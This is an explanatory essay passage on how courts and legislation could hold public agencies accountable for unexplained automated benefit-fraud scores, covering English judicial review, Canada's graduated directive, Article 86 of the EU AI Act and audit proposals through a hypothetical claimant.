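Even with all this information, Ms K. would need a court that could use it. English judicial review works mainly on written evidence because the parties usually agree on the facts and argue about the law. A dispute about a model would probably be partly about facts, such as whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

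Sales expects that judicial review procedure will have to change. A claimant may need to see the program's code, and if the code is commercially sensitive, the court may have to restrict it to a small group of lawyers and experts. Judges already admit expert evidence when a claimant alleges a serious technical error, and Sales thinks challenges to automated decisions will often qualify. Judges may also have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts, which he calls "alien to the traditional judicial review process". This would be slow and expensive, and few people whose benefits have just stopped could pay for it.

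The duty of candour cannot supply the missing explanation, because a public body can disclose only what it knows. If nobody at Ms K.'s agency knows why her claim scored 0.81, the agency will have to say so in its witness statement. The duty could still require the agency to disclose useful documents, such as test results, design papers and staff manuals. But a claimant needs some of these to persuade a judge that her case is arguable, and it is not settled whether the duty applies that early. Sales thinks it should when the challenge concerns an automated system. He also wants judges to be more willing to extend the three-month time limit.

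Judicial review usually examines one decision, but faults in a model may appear only across thousands. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court warned that judges are poorly equipped to use statistics to decide whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. Sales suggests bringing similar claims together or choosing a few as test cases. If there are signs of a fault affecting many people, he would also have the public body explain how the system works and what results it produces, instead of leaving the claimant to prove the fault. Judges already do something similar when one party holds all the information and stays silent.

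English law also requires a decision maker to take reasonable steps to inform itself, and Sales thinks this could include examining the risk that a system is biased. A court can enforce such a duty without understanding the model, because it only has to ask whether the agency tested the model for bias before using it. These are proposals in a lecture, though, and no English court has yet had to adopt them all. A judge who found a serious fault would also have to decide what to do about everyone else the system had affected. Sales suspects that courts would give an agency time to repair a generally effective system before ordering the agency to scrap it.

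### What a court can find without an explanation

Wrong data are the easiest fault to prove. Suppose the agency's records still list a second adult who has moved out of Ms K.'s address. Her expert corrects the entry and reruns the model. If the score falls from 0.81 to 0.72, the mistake caused the flag. If it falls only to 0.78, the model would have flagged her anyway. Some errors have no effect. Benhadi mentions a Dutch noise case in which somebody entered a forbidden correction, but the program automatically disregarded it.

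This test works only if the agency has kept the version of the model that produced the score and the data it used. An update from the supplier could make the original result impossible to reproduce. Advice from a language model is even harder to test because the model may answer the same question differently each time. The expert would need the official's exact request and would have to repeat it many times to see how often the answer changed.

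A court can also find bias by comparing many cases. If the agency disclosed the outcomes of all 10,000 suspensions, an expert could discover that suspended people with irregular earnings were innocent far more often than those with regular wages. A lawyer could not show this from her own clients' cases, because most people who go to a lawyer say they are innocent, whichever group they belong to. The agency's figures would be reliable only if somebody had investigated each claim after the suspension, because an agency that never investigated would have no record of its mistakes.

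A judge may not need an expert to see that officials used a model outside its tested purpose, because the judge can compare the test report with what they did. If the agency had tested its model on housing claims and then used it for disability claims, the judge could learn very little from the figure of 85 in 100. Sales points out that an official who uses a system's output for a decision it was not meant to support may be relying on an irrelevant consideration, which is a ground for finding a decision unlawful in England.

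Suppose, however, that Ms K.'s data are correct, the model ran properly, its error rates are the same for every group, and the agency used it only as tested. She could still be one of the 15 innocent people in every 100 it flags. Rerunning the model would produce 0.81 again. A court also could not easily tell whether some combination of her address and other details had acted as a proxy for her nationality. Figures for thousands of people might show that nationality affects scores in general, but not that it made the difference to hers. To learn whether she broke a rule, somebody would have to investigate what she did, and a court conducting judicial review does not normally do that.

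## Institutions that could keep such decisions accountable

Legislators could make the agency investigate Ms K.'s claim before it stops her payments, so that she does not have to find someone to investigate it afterwards. They could also make the agency keep better records, answer her questions or prove that its model works. None of these measures would explain why her claim scored 0.81, but some would make the score matter much less.

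| Measure | For the affected person | For a court | For the public | Main cost | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Payments continue until someone investigates | A breach that is easy to prove | A clear rule to debate | More investigators | Why the model flagged her |
| Checkable grounds and a recorded first view | A fact she can dispute | Evidence of what changed the official's mind | Figures on how often advice changes decisions | Time spent on every file | Why the model flagged her |
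| Records of the whole process | Little directly | Documents to test the agency's account | Findings, if someone publishes them | Staff time and stored personal data | How the model combined her data |
| Graduated duties | A fuller explanation when more is at stake | A published assessment to compare with practice | The same assessment | Reviews before launch | Why she got her score |
| A right to an explanation | An answer if she asks | A duty to enforce | Very little | A reply to each request | Possibly the model's logic |
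| Burden of proof on the agency | No need to prove a hidden fault | A clear result if evidence is missing | Better documentation | Some sound decisions fail | Why she got her score |
| Independent audits | Indirect protection | Expert findings | Error rates for different groups | Auditors and random checks | Any single decision |
| Public rule-setting | A small share in making the rules | Published standards | Influence over the system's purpose | Time, and a risk of outvoting minorities | Any single decision |

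### Limits on what a score can do

A legislature could bar agencies from relying on a prediction alone, except to choose which claims to examine first or to decide in the person's favour. Canada's immigration department already describes some of its AI tools in similar terms. A court could enforce such a limit without expert evidence, by asking what the agency had besides the prediction when it stopped someone's payments.

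Ms K.'s agency would probably object to the cost. Suppose the 10,000 people it flags each receive €800 a month and an investigation takes a month. If the agency keeps paying in the meantime, it will pay €6.8 million to the 8,500 people with wrongful claims and then have to try to recover it. If it suspends all payments first, it will withhold €1.2 million from 1,500 people who are entitled to the money, and some of them will miss their rent. The agency would also need 50 investigators for the 10,000 cases, if each can complete 200 a year. If it cannot afford them, it could raise its cut-off and investigate fewer people.

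Automatic approvals cause fewer problems because people rarely ask why an agency said yes, but they can disadvantage the people who don't get them. For example, a model might approve most applications immediately, while the applicants left waiting for an officer come mainly from a few countries. The agency could publish waiting times by nationality to show whether this is happening.

Triage also affects the people a model selects, as judges recognised in the cases about SyRI and airline passengers. So although a limit on use prevents the worst outcome for Ms K., somebody still has to check how the model chooses people.

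### Looking at the file before seeing the advice

A stricter rule would let an official act against someone only on checkable grounds, and would require the official to record her own view of the file before seeing the AI system's advice. The official handling Ms K.'s case might note the two late reports and propose the usual warning. The official would then look at the score and record whether it had changed her mind and what she planned to check. If this second entry proposed suspension without citing a new fact, a court could infer that the score had caused the change.

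This would not work if all the files on her desk were flagged, because she would know about the flag before she opened them. The agency could mix the 10,000 flagged claims with, for instance, 2,500 chosen at random from those the model had not flagged. Investigating these unflagged claims would also show what the model misses. If 3,500 of the 190,000 unflagged claims are wrongful, as in the earlier example, the agency should find about 46 among the 2,500. But it would have to investigate more than 2,400 honest people whom it had no reason to suspect.

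The official needs something to compare the score with if she is to judge independently, even if the order in which she sees things is changed. Research on human oversight suggests that people notice a system's mistakes mainly when they have information that the system lacks. The official therefore needs the time and the legal power to ask Ms K., her employer or her bank for information.

The agency would also have to keep the first entry. In *Mehrara* the court tolerated the deletion of such notes, so legislation would probably have to require agencies to preserve them and let courts see them. Officials who expect a judge to read their notes might write vaguely. The agency could make that harder with a form that requires the official to choose between paying, warning and investigating, and to cite the entries that led to her choice.

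### Records of the whole process

Judges need records to check whether officials followed rules like these. Cobbe and colleagues propose a broader standard, "reviewability", based on English administrative law. Judges in England look at how a public body reached its decision, and under this standard organisations would keep records that allow the same examination of an automated process. The records would begin when the organisation commissions the system and would cover the model's design, the choice of training data, the tests, individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation.

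They argue that problems often start outside the model, for instance in an organisation's purpose for using it or in the designers' assumptions. Even a perfect explanation of Ms K.'s score would not show who decided that a flag was enough to suspend payments, or whether anyone had considered the effect on people with irregular earnings. The minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off might contain this information.

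Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to fit their records to the people who will use them, rather than record everything, because a court, a regulator and a parliamentary committee ask different questions. Too much information can hide what matters. They distinguish "strategic opacity", where an organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way, from "inadvertent opacity", where it has not thought about what its readers need. If the agency sent Ms K. 40,000 lines of computer logs, she would learn no more than she does now. Detailed logs also raise privacy and surveillance concerns.

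They also think it is unfair to expect the people affected to understand and challenge models on their own. Their design helps Ms K. mostly through others who have the power to demand the records and the time to read them.

Public bodies do not reliably keep such records without pressure. Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, describes a 2023 report by Poland's Supreme Audit Office on the government's use of advanced analytical tools. The audited units lacked comprehensive risk-management procedures, full technical documentation of their algorithms, and ways to verify that the algorithms worked correctly.

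### Canada's graduated duties

Keeping full records and investigating every case would be excessive for a system that books appointments. Canada's federal government therefore varies its requirements according to the harm a system could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using a system, and publish the results. The assessment produces a score that places the system at one of four levels. In the 2023 text, which the government updated in June 2025, the main duties are these:

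| Level | Likely impact | Explanation | Who makes the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | A general one, published for common results | The system may | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | An individual one with every refusal or regulatory action | The system may | None |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | As for Level II | A person | The department's deputy head |
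| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | As for Level II | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II up, departments must also have at least one qualified expert review the system and must publish the review or a summary of it. The highest level requires at least two. If a supplier owns the software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits and court proceedings, and to let outsiders examine it. A similar clause in Houston's contract might have let teachers check their scores.

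The Directive applies to advice as well as to automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says it covers any score, recommendation or summary that a system generates and an officer sees while deciding. If an AI tool did summarise Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence, the Directive would apparently cover that tool even though an officer signed the refusal. However, the Directive applies only to systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020. Chinook dates from 2018, so it may be exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency is also outside the Directive, and departments can apply to an internal board for exceptions.

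If Ms K.'s agency were a Canadian federal department, its model could be rated Level II or Level III. The agency might choose Level II, which does not require a person to make the final decision, by arguing that a suspension is short-term and reversible because it can always restore the payments. A claimant who had been evicted in the meantime would call it Level III. The official in charge of the programme is normally also responsible for the assessment, and so has an interest in a lower level.

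At either level, the agency would owe Ms K. a meaningful explanation of "how and why" it made the decision. If it relied only on her score, it could explain how but not why. The more natural reading of the Directive is therefore that a department should not refuse people on an unexplained score alone. However, the Directive does not forbid inscrutable systems, and a department could argue that a good description of the model is meaningful enough.

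There is little evidence about how well departments comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which staff wrote for consultation, lists explanations, peer review and the timing of published assessments among the challenges and risks. The Directive is the government's instruction to its own departments, and the consequences it mentions for non-compliance are internal measures. A sample of refusal letters would be better evidence of the Directive's effect than the number of assessments published online.

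### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU has instead given people a right to an explanation. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, someone can demand an explanation from the organisation using an AI system if several conditions are met:

- The organisation made a decision about her on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure.
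- The decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions or restrict the right. The right applies only as far as EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, for example in the GDPR.

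Article 86 helps Ms K. mainly because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, and the official in her case acted on the output of such a system. She would not have to argue, as she might under the GDPR, that the score was itself the decision.

But the explanation could be rather empty. De Cooman, a legal scholar who has analysed the *SCHUFA* ruling, argues that Article 86 covers the AI system's role in the procedure but not its underlying logic, which the GDPR covers. De Cooman thinks the GDPR right does not apply if a person exercises effective control over each decision beforehand, leaving only Article 86. The agency could then perhaps comply by telling Ms K. that a model had flagged her claim and an official had suspended payments because of the flag.

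The European consumer organisation BEUC asks for more in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which says people should learn which of their data an organisation used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. Ms K.'s agency could say which data it used, but could not fully explain how it used them or reached the outcome. BEUC's paper is a lobbying position, and the wording of Article 86 allows courts to read it more narrowly.

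### Whether the 2026 amendments delayed the right

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council approved amendments that postponed many of the AI Act's duties. Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. It does not postpone Section 4 of Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the right in that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

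In practice, Ms K. probably cannot use this right yet. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk under that rule until December 2027, so Article 86 applies to nothing before then. Ms K. could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that legislators who wanted to postpone the right could have said so.

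A second obstacle is harder for her to overcome. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' designs later change significantly. Every system now in use falls into that group. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If judges read this literally, Ms K.'s agency could keep its present model unchanged and owe her no explanation under Article 86 until that date. She might reply that the transitional rule concerns the duties of those who build and use AI, not the rights of the people affected, but the text refers to the whole Act except its provisions on prohibited practices. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the point.

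The delay also makes it harder for people to discover that the right applies to them. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but that requirement has been postponed. A right to request an explanation is of little use to someone who, like Elsbury, can only guess whether officials used AI.

### Making the agency prove that its system works

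Szot, a Polish administrative lawyer, proposes making more of this information available without a request. Whenever an authority relied on a high-risk system, the case file would contain an "Algorithm Card" stating the system's purpose, the data it used, an outline of its logic, its version number, and quality measures such as accuracy and error rate. A checklist would set out what the authority must disclose before the decision, in its reasons, and on appeal. The person affected would learn which factors had the most influence, and the court would also see information about possible bias.

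The card matters mainly because Szot wants courts to treat the lack of it, or of equivalent documentation, as a serious procedural flaw that prevents them from reviewing the decision properly. He thinks opacity now shifts the burden of proof onto individuals, who have to show that a decision was faulty without seeing how the authority reached it. He would instead make the authority show that it used the system lawfully and that the system suited the case and works reliably and without discrimination. More complex and more automated systems would need stronger proof.

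Judges would ask whether the authority was justified in using the tool, whether the input data were correct and complete, and whether the authority had connected the output logically and lawfully to its decision. They would not have to inspect the code. The Hague court took a similar approach to SyRI.

The proposal is less helpful for an inscrutable model, because nobody can reliably outline its logic or list the factors that actually determined a particular score. Szot could accept this and say that the authority has failed to meet its burden. Or a court could accept a card that noted the gap and relied on test results. Ms K. would then be back to the argument from reliability, though with better evidence. The second outcome seems more likely if the agency uses scores only for triage.

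Shifting the burden also has a drawback, because an authority that loses its paperwork might have to restore payments to someone who did commit fraud. Courts could limit this risk by sending the case back for a proper investigation instead of ordering the authority to pay permanently.

Szot points to the Netherlands, which created a public register of government algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal. The register describes each algorithm's purpose, data and general logic. He also praises Estonia and Finland for building ethical rules into their AI programmes from the start. His evidence for those two countries is mainly their governments' own strategies and principles, which set out intentions but don't show how claimants fared.

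### Independent audits

When an agency fills in a card about its own model, someone else needs to check the card. Auditors can examine thousands of decisions at once, which an individual claimant cannot do. They can find out whether the agency's 85 per cent figure is still correct and whether the figure is much lower for people with irregular earnings.

Testing for ethnic discrimination requires data on ethnicity, which an agency may not be allowed to use. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments allow organisations that use high-risk systems to process such sensitive data exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, and they must delete the data afterwards. The new provision permits these tests but does not require organisations to run them.

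The same amendments let national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents through the authority that supervises AI systems. That authority must get the documents from the supplier or user if necessary. An equality body could therefore investigate Ms K.'s agency without waiting for her to sue. However, many of the duties to create those documents do not begin until December 2027.

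An auditor also has to be independent in practice. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviews by academics and civil society researchers, but also by experts from other government institutions and private vendors. A department that can choose its own reviewer may prefer a lenient one. A national audit office with its own budget, like Poland's, is better placed to criticise the government, although its findings do not by themselves restore anyone's payments.

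### Rules that the public helps to write

An audit can measure a model against a standard, but somebody has to set the standard. Abiri's proposal for "public constitutional AI" would give citizens a part in setting it. The proposal builds on the AI company Anthropic's method of training language models to follow a written set of principles. Citizens would deliberate on the principles, and "AI courts" would issue rulings on particular cases that could guide later training.

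The proposal suits language models better than Ms K.'s fraud model, which learned from past investigations and does not follow written principles. Citizens could still decide how the agency may use the model, since this raises questions of value that engineers have no special authority to answer. A citizens' panel that included benefit claimants might consider whether an address should count against anyone, how many honest people the agency may investigate for every fraud it finds, and whether a flag should ever be enough to stop payments.

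Such a panel would help meet the demand for publicity but would not make an individual output any easier to understand. No one can be sure that a language model follows its principles in each case, so officials would still have to check its advice. Participation also takes time. Legislators would need to prevent the panel from changing some protections for minorities, such as the ban on discrimination.

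### The notice Ms K. would receive

The strongest combination would first limit how the score is used, so that Ms K.'s 0.81 could lead only to an investigation. The official would record her own view of Ms K.'s file before looking at the score, then search for checkable grounds while the payments continued. The agency would keep the records, list its model in a public register and let outside auditors test it. If Ms K. appealed, the agency would have to prove the facts and show that it had used the model properly.

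If the investigation found nothing, she would receive a short letter that said so and her payments would never have stopped. Suppose instead that the official finds the undeclared bank account and Ms K. says the money is her mother's. After checking that answer, the agency could write:

> We have suspended your payments from 1 June because you did not declare a bank account in your name that holds €14,200. You must declare savings above €10,000. When we asked you about the account on 4 May, you told us that the money belongs to your mother. Your bank's records show that you paid your own rent from the account in March and April, and you have not sent us anything to show that the money is hers. If you do, we will reconsider. We checked your claim because a computer model gave it a score of 0.81, and we check all claims that score above 0.75. In our latest tests, 15 of every 100 claims the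 model selected turned out to be correct. We do not know why your claim received this score, and we did not treat the score as evidence against you. An official found the account by asking your bank. We attach the data about you that the model used. Please tell us if anything is wrong. You can also ask for the notes that the official made before and after she saw the score. You can appeal until 30 June, and a different official, who will not see the score, will examine the evidence again. You can then go to an independent tribunal, where we will have to prove the facts in this letter.

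According to the letter, the score is unexplained, but Ms K. can contest the suspension without an explanation. She can send a statement from her mother, dispute the rent payments or argue that the rule does not cover joint savings.

The agency would have spent more on her case than it does now, and when the investigator found no proof, some people would keep receiving money they were not entitled to. A legislature might accept a shorter procedure for small sums, but it should not save money this way when a person's main income is at stake.

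Ms K. also cannot learn from the letter why the agency checked her account rather than that of a neighbour with the same undeclared savings. Auditors could find out whether the model selects people like her more often than people like her neighbour, and the public could then demand a different rule.
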